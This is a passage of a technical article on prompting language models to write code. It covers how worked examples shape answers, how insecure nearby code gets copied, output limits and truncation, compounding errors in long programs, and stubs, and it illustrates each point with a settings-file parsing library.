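Running the answer in an empty file checks for both problems. A tool such as Pyflakes, which reads Python code without running it, also lists undefined names. The remedy is to keep tables inside the function that uses them and to state in the prompt which imports and helpers the new code can use.

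### A function with the same name

In whole projects, a model may copy an existing function that has the same name as the requested one, a failure that Li and colleagues also saw. Suppose the settings library already has a `parse_size` for images, which turns "640x480" into a width and a height. An answer that splits its input at the letter "x" was almost certainly copied from that function, and it fails the first test case.

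An older `parse_size` that counts 1,024 bytes to a kilobyte would be harder to spot because its code looks right for the task, but the "2.5MB" test case would still catch it. If the answer closely matches another function in the prompt, the user should check that both are meant to do the same thing. The simplest remedy is to leave the same-named function out of the prompt. If the model needs to see it, a line above it should state its module and purpose.

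### Bugs and weak practices

A worked example with a bug can lead to new code with a similar bug. In 2021, Chen and colleagues showed Codex solutions with subtle bugs before giving it a new problem. Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct solutions, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models.

Evidence about newer models is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security issues in AI coding tools, tested models on 200 functions from real software, with known vulnerabilities of 75 types. One group of models saw the vulnerable version of each function and the other saw the repaired version. The group that saw repaired code reproduced the vulnerabilities no less often than the other group. The survey takes this as a sign that modern models resist copying flaws from a single example. However, the models may have written the flaws regardless of which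 version they saw, which would not be resistance.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found strong copying in much newer models. They tested coding agents, which are models run in a loop with tools for reading files, writing code and running it. For 20 tasks in five real C and C++ projects, they removed code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to fill the gap. Each task had two versions, which differed only in how secure the similar code elsewhere in the project was. The more secure code, for instance, checked lengths before copying data.

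An answer counted as secure if the project still built and a known exploit no longer worked. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure answers fell from 91.0 percent when the nearby code was secure to 42.0 percent when it was insecure. The average drop across five models was 35.4 percentage points, and the smallest was 25.0.

The effect was much smaller when the agents did not need the existing code. In 96 tasks, three agents wrote a new web service alongside unrelated, finished services. They picked up both good and bad practices from those services. Compared with an empty project, the share of new services that were correct and secure was 3.4 points lower on average alongside insecure services and 4.4 points higher alongside secure ones.

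Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Telling GLM 5.3 to follow the structure and style of the existing services doubled its loss from insecure neighbouring services, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code returned Claude Opus 5 to its score in an empty project but did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with the instruction to follow the existing style, so the agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, good and bad.

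The agents identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9 percent of cases when asked to review their own vulnerable code. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5 percent of cases.

The agents in that study found the insecure code themselves, whereas a worked example comes with an implied instruction to imitate it. Telling the agents to follow existing style increased the copying, so a flawed worked example may well do more harm than a flawed file nearby. Sun and colleagues also cite older research by Pearce and others, in which putting a secure or vulnerable function in the prompt changed how secure GitHub Copilot's code was. That setup is closer to one-shot prompting, but Copilot was a much weaker tool then.

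Even the rewritten `parse_duration` has a weakness. It accepts "1h1h" and returns 7,200, because its pattern allows any number of parts in any order. An invented but plausible answer to the `parse_size` request keeps that structure:

```
import re
from decimal import Decimal

def parse_size(text: str) -> int:
    bytes_per_unit = {"B": 1, "KB": 10**3, "MB": 10**6, "GB": 10**9}
    text = text.upper()
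    if not re.fullmatch(r"(\d+(\.\d+)? *[KMG]?B)+", text):
        raise ValueError(f"not a file size: {text!r}")
    parts = re.findall(r"(\d+(?:\.\d+)?) *([KMG]?B)", text)
    return sum(int(Decimal(n) * bytes_per_unit[unit]) for n, unit in parts)
```

This function passes both visible test cases and rejects an empty string, a negative number and a missing unit. It also accepts "1MB500KB" and returns 1,500,000, although the specification allows only one number and one unit. The plus sign at the end of the first pattern and the call to `sum` come from the worked example, whose task required adding up several parts.

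You can find such faults by running the worked example on the kinds of bad input that the new function must reject, then fix them before using the example. A stricter pattern for `parse_duration` is `(?=\d)(\d+h)?(\d+m)?(\d+s)?`, which allows each unit at most once and in order. The `parse_size` specification also needs a line such as "`parse_size("1MB500KB")` must raise ValueError", since even a correct duration parser accepts several parts. For security-sensitive code, the results of Sun and colleagues support asking the model to review its answer for vulnerabilities in a separate request, though by their figures this would miss roughly three flaws in ten.

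### A design fixed too early

A bug-free worked example can still lead a model to the wrong design. The clearest case comes from engineering construction, not programming. *BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had models build structures out of parts in Besiege, a game with realistic physics. One task was to build a bridge that could hold a load across a gap. The paper compared a prompt with no worked example to one that contained a very strong bridge, which could hold a load of 1,000, and ran each prompt 64 times.

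| Model | Success, no worked example | Success, one worked example | Average load, no worked example | Average load, one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 65.6% | 324.9 | 294.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 25.0% | 181.2 | 160.6 |

GPT-5's loss of 13 successes out of 64 is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.007 in a test of two proportions). GPT-4o's loss of 10 is less certain (p is about 0.06). Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to the worked example, which they say made the models' designs less varied and pushed them to copy the bridge in the prompt instead of designing their own. The copies seem to have failed often, because a faithful copy would have held 1,000, yet the average load fell. A good design may be harder to reproduce step by step than a simpler one the model planned itself.

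The effect is probably smaller for `parse_size`, because a function with a precise specification leaves fewer choices open than the design of a bridge does. But the model could still copy the loop in the original `parse_duration`, which reads its input one character at a time. It would then have to add branches for the decimal point, spaces, capital letters and two-letter units. The result might pass every test and still be harder to read than a version that matches the whole input at once.

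The model has more chances to make this kind of mistake in the settings library. If the worked example is a function with its own table of units, the model may write dozens of functions that each contain a table and repeat the same few lines. A single function that takes the table as an argument could replace most of them.

A user can check whether the model copied its design from the worked example by requesting a version without the example and comparing the two. If the version without it is shorter or has fewer special cases, and passes the same tests, the example probably caused the extra length or special cases. The user can then choose an example with a more suitable design, or keep only the signature and comments of the original. If the design is still undecided, it makes sense to ask for a plan before showing the model any code to imitate.

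## How many lines fit: context window, output limit and the cost of the example

A worked example also takes up space in the context window. In 2020, an example of about 40 lines filled a fifth of GPT-3's window and shortened the longest possible program by the same amount. In late 2026, the same example doesn't shorten the program, because the model reaches its output limit long before it fills the window. That limit allows roughly 9,000 lines in one answer, although errors start to appear in much shorter programs.

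### The bound

The prompt, the reasoning and the answer share the context window, and the reasoning and the answer also share the output limit. Let W be the window, O the output limit, P the length of the prompt and R the number of reasoning tokens, and let t be the average number of tokens in a line of code. Then

lines ≤ min(W − P − R, O − R) / t

Reasoning appears in both terms, so it shortens the longest possible program whichever limit applies. At ten tokens a line, every 1,000 reasoning tokens reduce the maximum by 100 lines. The prompt, including the worked example, appears only in the window term, so it lowers the maximum only when W − P is smaller than O. Any explanation the model writes around the program also takes tokens from the code, so the formula gives only a maximum.

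The vendors' documentation confirms that reasoning counts towards the output limit. OpenAI lets programmers cap an answer with `max_output_tokens`, which covers reasoning tokens, visible text and some hidden formatting tokens. The reasoning also takes up space in the context window, though the programmer never sees it. Anthropic likewise counts Claude's reasoning towards its cap, `max_tokens`. Some Claude models also accept a separate budget for reasoning, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes that budget as a target and `max_tokens` as the hard limit.

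R is the hardest quantity to predict. According to OpenAI, its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. A user can reduce R with a lower effort setting but can't set it to zero on the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that turn reasoning off, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists reasoning as always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

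### Tokens per line

The value of t depends on the language, the coding style and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. For a rough estimate, the original `parse_duration` function has ten lines and 287 characters, counting line breaks. At four characters per token, OpenAI's rule of thumb for English, that would be about 72 tokens, or seven per line. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* equates a million tokens with roughly 2.5 million characters. At that rate the function takes about 115 tokens, or between 11 and 12 per line.

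Neither ratio is specific to code. Code has more punctuation than prose, which raises the token count, but a tokenizer that packs runs of spaces together, as Codex's did, lowers it. Indentation makes up 68 of the 287 characters. The calculations below use ten tokens a line, a reasonable round figure between the two estimates.

The number of tokens per line also depends on the language. Many lines of Java or C contain only a closing brace, which lowers the average but makes the program longer. An 8,000-line limit therefore allows a different amount of program in Java than in Python.

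The tokenizer can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7, and a million tokens now hold about 555,000 words instead of 750,000. The same prose takes about 35 percent more tokens, so an output limit of 128,000 tokens holds about 71,000 words instead of 96,000. The increase for code may be larger or smaller.

For a real project, it's better to measure t than to look it up. The user asks the model for one typical function, takes the output token count that the service reports, subtracts the reasoning tokens and divides by the number of lines in the function. OpenAI reports the reasoning tokens separately with each response.

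### The same prompt in 2020 and 2026

Suppose the task specification takes 150 tokens and the worked example takes 400, making the example about 40 lines and much longer than `parse_duration`. The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-6 Astra, whose limits come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The 40,000 reasoning tokens are an assumption, towards the high end of what OpenAI describes.

| | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
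|---|---|---|
| Context window | 2,048 | 1,050,000 |
| Specification and worked example | 550 | 550 |
| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 40,000 |
| Room left in the window | 1,498 | 1,009,450 |
| Room left under the output limit | no separate limit | 88,000 |
| Longest program, at 10 tokens a line | about 150 lines | about 8,800 lines |

In 2020 the worked example took up 19.5 percent of the context window. Without it, the longest program would have been about 190 lines instead of 150, so a user who wanted a long program had reason to shorten the example or leave it out. Some early users had even less room. The 512-token limit that Sharif Shameem ran into with tables of web page code would hold about 50 lines.

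In 2026 the example takes up 0.04 percent of the context window, and the longest possible answer is 8,800 lines with or without it. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, which is its window minus its output limit, so no prompt can reduce the room for an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens and an output limit of 128,000, so a prompt reduces the room for an answer only if it exceeds 872,000 tokens, the length of more than 2,000 worked examples of this size.

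The figure of 8,800 lines is rough. With the two estimates of t from `parse_duration`, 88,000 tokens hold about 7,700 to 12,000 lines. If the model uses 80,000 tokens for reasoning instead of 40,000, only 4,800 lines fit at ten tokens a line.

The settings-file library's 50 functions, at ten lines each, come to about 500 lines. GPT-3 could fit 15 of the functions in one answer. A current model could fit all 50 more than 17 times over, so the library would fit even with thorough comments and tests.

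### What the example costs in money

Vendors charge for both the prompt and the answer, and tokens in the answer cost more. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. TrustList, a software review site, gives the same prices for OpenAI's model in its listing *GPT-6.2 Astra*. At these prices, the 400-token worked example costs about a third of a cent per request. An answer that uses the whole output limit of 128,000 tokens costs $5.12, or 1,600 times as much.

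Output costs five times as much as input, so the example pays for itself if it shortens the answer by 80 tokens, or about eight lines of code. An example that stops a model from writing long explanations could plausibly do this. In Bohr's experiment, two short demonstration functions cut the first version of the program by about 520 tokens, which at these prices cost as much as 2,600 tokens of prompt. The saving disappears if the example leads the model to write longer code or reason for longer.

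Sending the same example many times can cost even less. For GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList gives a price of $0.40 per million tokens for input already stored from an earlier request, a twentieth of the normal price. Pasting in a large codebase can raise the price per token. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the entire request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens, a length that a few worked examples will never reach.

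### How the limits grew

The larger Codex model that OpenAI offered to programmers in 2021 had a context window of 4,096 tokens, twice GPT-3's. Much longer windows first appeared in 2023, when Anthropic extended Claude's to 100,000 tokens. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of up to a million tokens.

At first, models with longer context windows could not necessarily write longer answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, could read 128,000 tokens but write only 4,096, or about 400 lines of code. The table shows the most each model could write in one answer to the same 550-token prompt, before subtracting any tokens used for reasoning.

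| Model | Context window | Output limit | Lines, at 10 tokens a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 2,048 | none of its own | 150 |
| Codex (2021) | 4,096 | none of its own | 350 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 128,000 | 4,096 | 410 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 200,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 400,000 | 128,000 | 12,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | 12,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | 12,800 |

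The context window grew more than thirtyfold between Codex and GPT-4 Turbo, while the longest program that fit grew by about 60 lines. The output limit then rose from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens in about two years.

The output limit has stayed at 128,000 tokens since then. GPT-5.2 had that limit, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same limit for GPT-5.5 and the three versions of GPT-5.6, although their context windows are more than two and a half times the size of GPT-5.2's. All four current Claude models, from the cheap Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, also stop at 128,000, so paying for a stronger model doesn't raise the limit.

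Users who can wait can get longer answers from some models by submitting the request as a batch job, which runs in the background at half price. In a batch job, Claude Opus 5 and several other Anthropic models can write up to 300,000 tokens per answer, but Claude Fable 5.1 cannot. If 40,000 of those tokens go to reasoning, that leaves room for about 26,000 lines.

### Answers that stop too early

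When a model reaches a limit, the software cuts off its output, even in the middle of a line. This is called truncation. The reliable way to detect it is to read the status that the service returns with the answer. OpenAI marks the response "incomplete" and gives `max_output_tokens` as the reason. Many other services report a finish reason of "length".

A model can also run out of tokens while it is still reasoning, in which case the user pays for the prompt and the reasoning but gets no program. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together when first using its reasoning models. A model that uses 20,000 of those for reasoning has room for only 500 lines of code.

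Anthropic has changed what happens when the prompt and `max_tokens` together exceed Claude's context window. With models before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the service silently lowered `max_tokens` until the request fitted, so a user who had asked for a long answer could get a short one. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet on, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking models*, such a request returned an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, the model writes until the window is full and the service returns `model_context_window_exceeded`. A program that checks only whether the answer reached `max_tokens` would miss this.

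Someone using a chat window may see no status at all and has to judge from the code. An unfinished line or an open bracket is easy to spot. A cut between lines is harder to see in Python, as in this version of `parse_size`:

```
def parse_size(text: str) -> int:
    bytes_per_unit = {"b": 1, "kb": 10**3, "mb": 10**6, "gb": 10**9}
    amount, unit = split_quantity(text)
    if unit not in bytes_per_unit:
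        raise ValueError(f"unknown unit: {text!r}")
```

The last line, which should return the result, is missing. The function returns `None` for "2.5MB", which the test case catches, but Python still loads the file without errors. The same cut in Java or C would leave a brace unclosed, and the compiler would reject the file. A cut between two functions is even harder to notice, because the settings library would load normally with 37 of its 50 functions. A few lines of code can find the missing functions by comparing the names in the file with the list in the specification.

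Chat models usually put code between fences, which are lines of three backticks, so an answer cut off inside a code block has no closing fence. But a missing closing fence is not a reliable sign that an answer was cut off, because models also get fences wrong in complete answers. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, studied such errors in nine models, using prompts for Markdown documents that contained code. They excluded all truncated answers, and when the prompt asked for an outer fence of three characters, the fences balanced in only 69.8 percent of the answers.

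### How often truncation happens

Lee and Kang capped every model's answers at 7,168 tokens. Gemma 2 9B had the smallest context window, 8,000 tokens, and this was the most that would fit after leaving room for the prompt. The cap cut off 608 of 37,611 answers, or 1.6 percent, and they had to exclude these. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 503 of them, 12 percent of its answers. GPT-4o had none and Claude Sonnet 4 had one.

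All the models answered the same prompts, so the difference came from how much they wrote. Gemini's answers were two to three times as long as the others', and it sometimes repeated a single character until it hit the cap. A smaller version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, hit the cap on 19.2 percent of the prompts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate also varied with the programming language in the prompt. It was 26.1 percent for Go, 22.2 percent for both JavaScript and TypeScript, 17.2 percent for C++ and 2.2 percent for Shell. Lee and Kang think the model wrote more for languages with wordier syntax. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Java is also wordy and its rate was only 5.0 percent. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so the same cap would cut off more answers from a modern reasoning model.

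Raising the cap helps a model that needs more room, but not one stuck in a loop, which can fill any window with repetitive code. Austin and colleagues still saw pronounced overruns with their poorer prompts when the window was 1,024 tokens instead of 512, although the reference solutions to their problems averaged only 6.8 lines, or about 70 tokens, and the longest had 50 lines. On a current model, a loop that runs to the output limit costs about $5, so a cap of a few times the expected length is more sensible than the maximum.

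### Asking the model to continue

The usual response to a truncated program is to type "continue". This often works in a chat window, but it has several weaknesses.

The model may not resume exactly where it stopped. It may start the interrupted function again, add an introductory sentence or change the indentation. If a file defines `parse_date` twice, Python uses the later definition without raising an error, even if the two versions differ.

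Joining the two answers automatically can also break the code. The first answer has no closing fence, and the second normally begins with a new opening fence followed by the word "python". Under CommonMark, the standard definition of Markdown, a fence followed by a language name cannot close a block. Software that joins the answers before extracting the code will therefore include that line in the program, which will cause a syntax error.

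The model may also have lost its plan. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 don't receive the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so a model that designed the library before writing it would have to infer the design from the unfinished code. GPT-5.6 models keep earlier reasoning by default, as long as the new request has access to the earlier response, but the reasoning doesn't carry over if the user switches to a model from another family.

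Continuing an unfinished program means including it in the next prompt. For 88,000 tokens of code, this costs about 70 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price, which is cheap compared with writing the program again. If the model ran out of tokens during its reasoning, there is no code to continue from.

A cleaner repair is to delete the unfinished function and ask for the missing functions by name, with the same specification and worked example in the prompt. Each new answer then starts at the beginning of a function, and the user can run that function's tests before adding it to the file.

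## Why longer programs go wrong before the limit is reached

The settings-file library fits easily in one answer, but its 50 functions may not all be correct, because correctness starts to fall at lengths far below any output limit.

### Thirteen string operations

The Codex paper of 2021 contains the classic experiment. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 building blocks, each a line of English paired with a line of Python that changes a string. The blocks delete every "e", turn spaces into exclamation points, convert to lowercase, cut characters from both ends, delete vowels, delete every third character, drop the last half of the characters, triple the spaces, reverse the order of the words, drop the first half of the words, add "apples" after each word, capitalise every other character, and delete punctuation. Joining several descriptions gives a task of any length, and joining the matching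 lines of code gives its solution. A task made from three blocks would look something like this:

```
def change(s: str):
    """Convert the string to lowercase, then remove all vowels,
    then reverse the order of the words."""
    s = s.lower()
    s = "".join(char for char in s if char not in "aeiouAEIOU")
    s = " ".join(s.split()[::-1])
    return s
```

Each added operation cut the pass rate of the largest Codex model by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, four added operations reduce it to between a sixteenth and an eightieth of its original value, even though the solution is only a few lines long. Chen and colleagues point out that, unlike the model, a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain any number.

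The code for one of the 13 blocks, "remove every third character", is faulty. It counts from zero, so it deletes the first, fourth and seventh characters and turns "abcdef" into "bcef" instead of "abde". A model that followed the description would fail that step, but one faulty block can't explain why the success rate halves with each added block.

Codex also failed to apply each operation to the right variable. Asked to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of the four numbers, it changed `y` and `x`, left `w` unchanged, and returned `z * w`. "Program Synthesis with Large Language Models", the paper that introduced MBPP, reported similar partial solutions the same year. In one problem, the model had to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. One solution counted the digits correctly but never looped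 over the substrings.

### The compounding model

This kind of decline would occur if each part of a program were right with probability p, independently of the others. A program with n parts would then be right with probability p^n. The Codex result corresponds to a p between a third and a half for each added operation. Current language models do far better than that on simple functions, but even when p is high, p^n becomes small for large n.

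| Chance that one function is right | 10 functions | 50 functions | 200 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

At p = 0.98, the settings library is fully correct about 36 times in 100. To reach 90 percent, each function would need to be correct 99.8 percent of the time. Failed attempts at p = 0.98 are usually close to correct. Across all attempts, an average of one function in the 50 is wrong, and 37 percent of attempts have exactly one mistake.

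The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose a model misunderstands the library's rule for spaces in 1 percent of its attempts, and every function then fails. In the other attempts, each function fails independently 1 percent of the time. A single function is still right about 98 percent of the time, but the whole library is now right 60 percent of the time instead of 36. If all the failures came together, the library would be right 98 percent of the time. For the same accuracy per function, shared mistakes make a fully correct library more likely, but they also break many functions at once.

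Connections between the parts, by contrast, make a correct program less likely. The function that loads a settings file might catch `ValueError` from each converter and report the line number. If a few converters raise `KeyError` for an unknown unit, as the original `parse_duration` does, a mistyped unit in the file crashes the loader. Those converters can still pass their own tests if none of the tests includes an unknown unit. With 50 such connections, each right 99 percent of the time, the 36 percent chance of a correct program falls to 22 percent.

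### Tests of the independence assumption

Several experiments from 2026 found steeper declines in success than independent failures would produce. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) combined existing coding problems into larger ones and checked that each combination had a solution. In one type of task, a model had to repair several bugs whose fixes touch the same file, such as two bugs in a Python library for printing tables, one that shifts column headers and another that adds headers to empty input. In the worst case, the strongest model's success rate fell from 94 percent with one problem to 35 percent with three. Independent failures would have given 83 percent. The tasks were bug repair, proofs and code analysis, so the size of the drop may not carry over to writing new programs.

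This can happen even when the problems don't interact. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts and put several of them, unchanged, in one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions in the prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. Several smaller open models lost more.

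The likely cause is that models reason less about each question when there are more of them. Reasoning tokens per question shrank roughly in proportion to k^m, where k is the number of questions and the median m was −0.54. With ten questions, each therefore got about 29 percent as much reasoning as it would alone. Questions that needed long reasoning were affected most, and quick factual questions were barely affected. A given model failed on mostly the same questions whatever the size of the group.

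None of these were programming questions. If the same is true of code, most of the settings library would be safe, because a converter like `parse_size` takes little thought. The errors would be in the few hard functions, such as one that reads dates with time zones, and asking for the whole library again would probably get the same ones wrong.

The type of data matters too. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model trained to predict what code does when it runs. The researchers kept 15 string functions whose results it predicted correctly 95.3 percent of the time on average. Accuracy was 75 percent for functions nested two deep and 25 percent for five deep. If errors were independent, it would have been 91 and 79 percent. With other types of data, the model was always right at a depth of five. Codex's steep decline may therefore be partly due to the use of strings, although predicting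 a result differs from writing the code.

*Playing Psychic* (2026) found a similar difference between kinds of task when it chained tasks from existing code benchmarks for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Accuracy dropped only a little when the models traced short Python functions one after another, but it dropped much faster when they had to fill gaps that depended on distant code. In the gap-filling tasks, the models lost track of values passed between functions or reasoned in circles until they ran out of tokens.

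### Correctness and length in single answers

The clearest recent figures for writing whole programs come from factory automation. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 301 tasks in Structured Text, a language for the controllers that run industrial equipment. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and each wrote one program per task. A controller reads its inputs and then updates its outputs in a repeating cycle. A program counted as correct only if its outputs matched those of a reference program after every cycle.

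| Lines in the reference program | Tasks | Programs that compiled | Correct programs | Correct, of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 75 | 90.8% | 87.2% | 96% |
| 21–40 | 145 | 88.6% | 80.4% | 91% |
| 41–80 | 54 | 72.9% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Over 80 | 27 | 72.7% | 48.6% | 67% |

The longest reference program has 170 lines, so output limits have little to do with these results. The last column is the most worrying for a user. It shows that among programs that compiled, 4 percent of the shortest were wrong, compared with 33 percent of the longest, so compiling successfully is weaker evidence of correctness for a long program.

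Longer tasks are usually harder too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. The share of correct programs also falls more slowly than it would if every line carried the same risk of error. At the shortest group's risk per line, only about a quarter of 100-line programs would be correct.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, varied the length of the request directly. One of their tasks, which is close to the settings library, is to write a library of 5 to 500 Python functions. They measure accuracy by running the code and dividing the number of correct functions by the number requested. Multiplying that accuracy by the number requested gives the average number of correct functions per answer, here for the simpler English instructions.

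| Model | 20 requested | 50 requested | 100 requested | 200 requested | 500 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 40 | 85 | 121 | 163 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 50 | 35 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 49 | 49 | 44 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 50 | 92 | 199 | 141 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 | 49 | 100 | 90 | 169 |

With more complex instructions, every model declined markedly once the request passed 100 functions.

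Compounding errors don't seem to explain these numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced three correct functions whether asked for 100, 200 or 500, which suggests that it wrote a small sample and stopped. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off just below 50. An output limit could explain DeepSeek-V3's result, but it can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced only three.

An intervention on Qwen2.5 7B supports the idea that early stopping causes many of the failures. As the model wrote, the researchers' software blocked it from ending its answer before the last section and, once a section was long enough, made the heading of the next one more probable. The share of correct functions rose from 45.0 to 90.5 percent for requests of 200 functions, and from 33.7 to 66.8 percent for requests of 500. The model could evidently write many of the missing functions. All the models in this study are old by late-2026 standards,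 and the functions didn't have to work together, so the table is a better guide to how long answers fail than to the length at which a current model would fail.

### Long web pages

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LongWebBench*, tested stronger models on a different kind of long program. They gave 13 models screenshots of 490 real web pages, each more than three screens tall, and asked for the code. They set each model's output cap to its maximum, and used a temperature of zero where the service allowed it. GPT-4o compared each result with the original and scored it from 0 to 10. The table covers the setting in which models received each screenshot as a series of screen-sized images.

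| Model | Output cap in tokens | Valid, complete pages | Overall score | Score for page length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64,000 | 99.6% | 7.22 | 7.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 99.4% | 6.74 | 6.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64,000 | 100% | 6.53 | 6.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64,000 | 98.0% | 6.43 | 6.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64,000 | 99.6% | 6.14 | 5.33 |
| GLM-4.6V | 32,000 | 88.2% | 5.96 | 5.65 |
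| GPT-4o | 16,384 | 99.8% | 3.53 | 2.02 |

Scores generally fell as pages got longer. Truncation can't be the main reason for the leading models, because nearly all their pages were complete. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o finished almost every page properly but scored 2 out of 10 for length, so its pages were much too short.

A second test measured whether generated pages worked. Software agents tried 507 tasks, such as filtering a list or submitting a form, on 129 pages. When Gemini 3 Pro generated each page from a single long screenshot, its pages supported 87.3 percent of the individual steps and 58.4 percent of whole tasks, but only 17.8 percent of the pages supported every task set for them.

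With an average of 3.9 tasks per page, the compounding model predicts that about 12 percent of pages would fully work if failures were independent. The actual share was about 1.5 times that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better than predicted, with 21.8 percent of its pages fully working against a predicted 13 percent. Working features tended to occur on the same pages. Failures in a long program can evidently cluster, as they did here, or multiply, as they did when Fang and colleagues combined bugs. A figure like 36 percent for the settings library is therefore a rough estimate for planning.

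### Stubs and missing parts

Models asked for a lot of code sometimes write less than requested. He et al. describe two common forms of this. A model may stop after 10 of 40 sections and close with a friendly remark, or it may write the first few sections and jump to the last. The service reports such an answer as finished, so the status check that catches truncation doesn't detect it.

A stub is harder to notice, because the function is present but does nothing:

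```
def parse_colour(text: str) -> tuple[int, int, int]:
    # TODO: same pattern as parse_size
    pass
```

Python loads this without an error, and checking the function names against the specification finds nothing missing. The earliest models wrote stubs even for short tasks. The Codex paper prints 64 randomly chosen answers to eight problems. Two of them contain only `pass`, one of them with a "TODO" comment, and a third contains only `return 0`. Such placeholders are common in public code, so a model trained on it has seen many.

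Counting lines isn't a reliable check. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, found that functions written by four models were on average 8 to 62 percent longer than those in the original programs. A 500-line answer could contain 35 long functions instead of 50 short ones. Shorter or simpler code isn't necessarily a bad sign either. Nogueira and colleagues found that generated solutions to contest problems were simpler than the reference solutions in every language they tested except Python.

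A stub goes unnoticed if it passes the tests. *ProgramBench* ran each test on a trivially wrong program. Without quality checks on the tests, 18.5 percent of them passed, compared with 3.7 percent with the checks. The same method works for the settings library. The user writes a file in which all 50 functions just return `None`, runs the tests on it, and strengthens any test that passes. The user then runs the tests on a second file in which every function raises `ValueError`. If all of a function's tests pass, they cover only bad input.

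### What running the tests recovers

The p^n figure applies to code that nobody has run. If tests catch nine out of ten faulty functions and the model repairs all of those, the failure rate per function drops from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance of a fully correct library rises from 36 to 90 percent.

Gains in practice are smaller. For the factory-control tasks, Chen, Hu and colleagues had each model write five programs, allowed one repair for each program that failed to compile, and picked the best by running tests that the model had written beforehand. The share of correct programs rose from 74.6 to 83.3 percent across the eight models, but GPT-5.5, the strongest at the start, gained only 2.3 points. Raising the number of candidates from five to eight used 38.8 percent more tokens and brought no improvement. If a model misreads the specification, its program and its tests may contain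 the same mistake, and the program will pass.

Repair also gets harder as the program grows. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) averaged nine models' results by the length of the faulty program. In longer programs, the models fixed fewer of the bugs and passed fewer tests, and a larger share of their edits changed correct code. A wrong function is therefore easier to fix when the model is given just that function and its tests than when it is given all 500 lines.

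### Why one short worked example changes little

`parse_duration` shows the model how to write one converter. The settings library also needs a loader, a rule for options that a file sets twice, a common way to report errors and perhaps a shared helper. A worked example of a single function contains none of these, so the model has to invent how the parts connect, and it may do so differently in function 3 and function 40.

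The example can affect p, and raising p from 98 to 98.5 percent would lift the chance of a correct 50-function library from 36 to 47 percent. But the experiments in earlier sections give little reason to expect even that gain from a current model writing ordinary Python. A flaw in the example can also spread. If the model copies the pattern that accepts "1h1h" into 20 converters, the library has 20 related bugs, and tests modelled on the same example will probably miss them all.

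A longer worked example, such as a complete small library with its own loader, would at least show how parts connect, but the experiments above don't test whether it works. The nearest evidence concerns training, which made one model write more but get less code right. He and colleagues tested LongWriter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had trained further on long texts. In the 100-section story task, it wrote about 6,300 words on average, while the original Llama wrote 350. In the task of writing 100 Python functions, it got 33 right and the original got 92.

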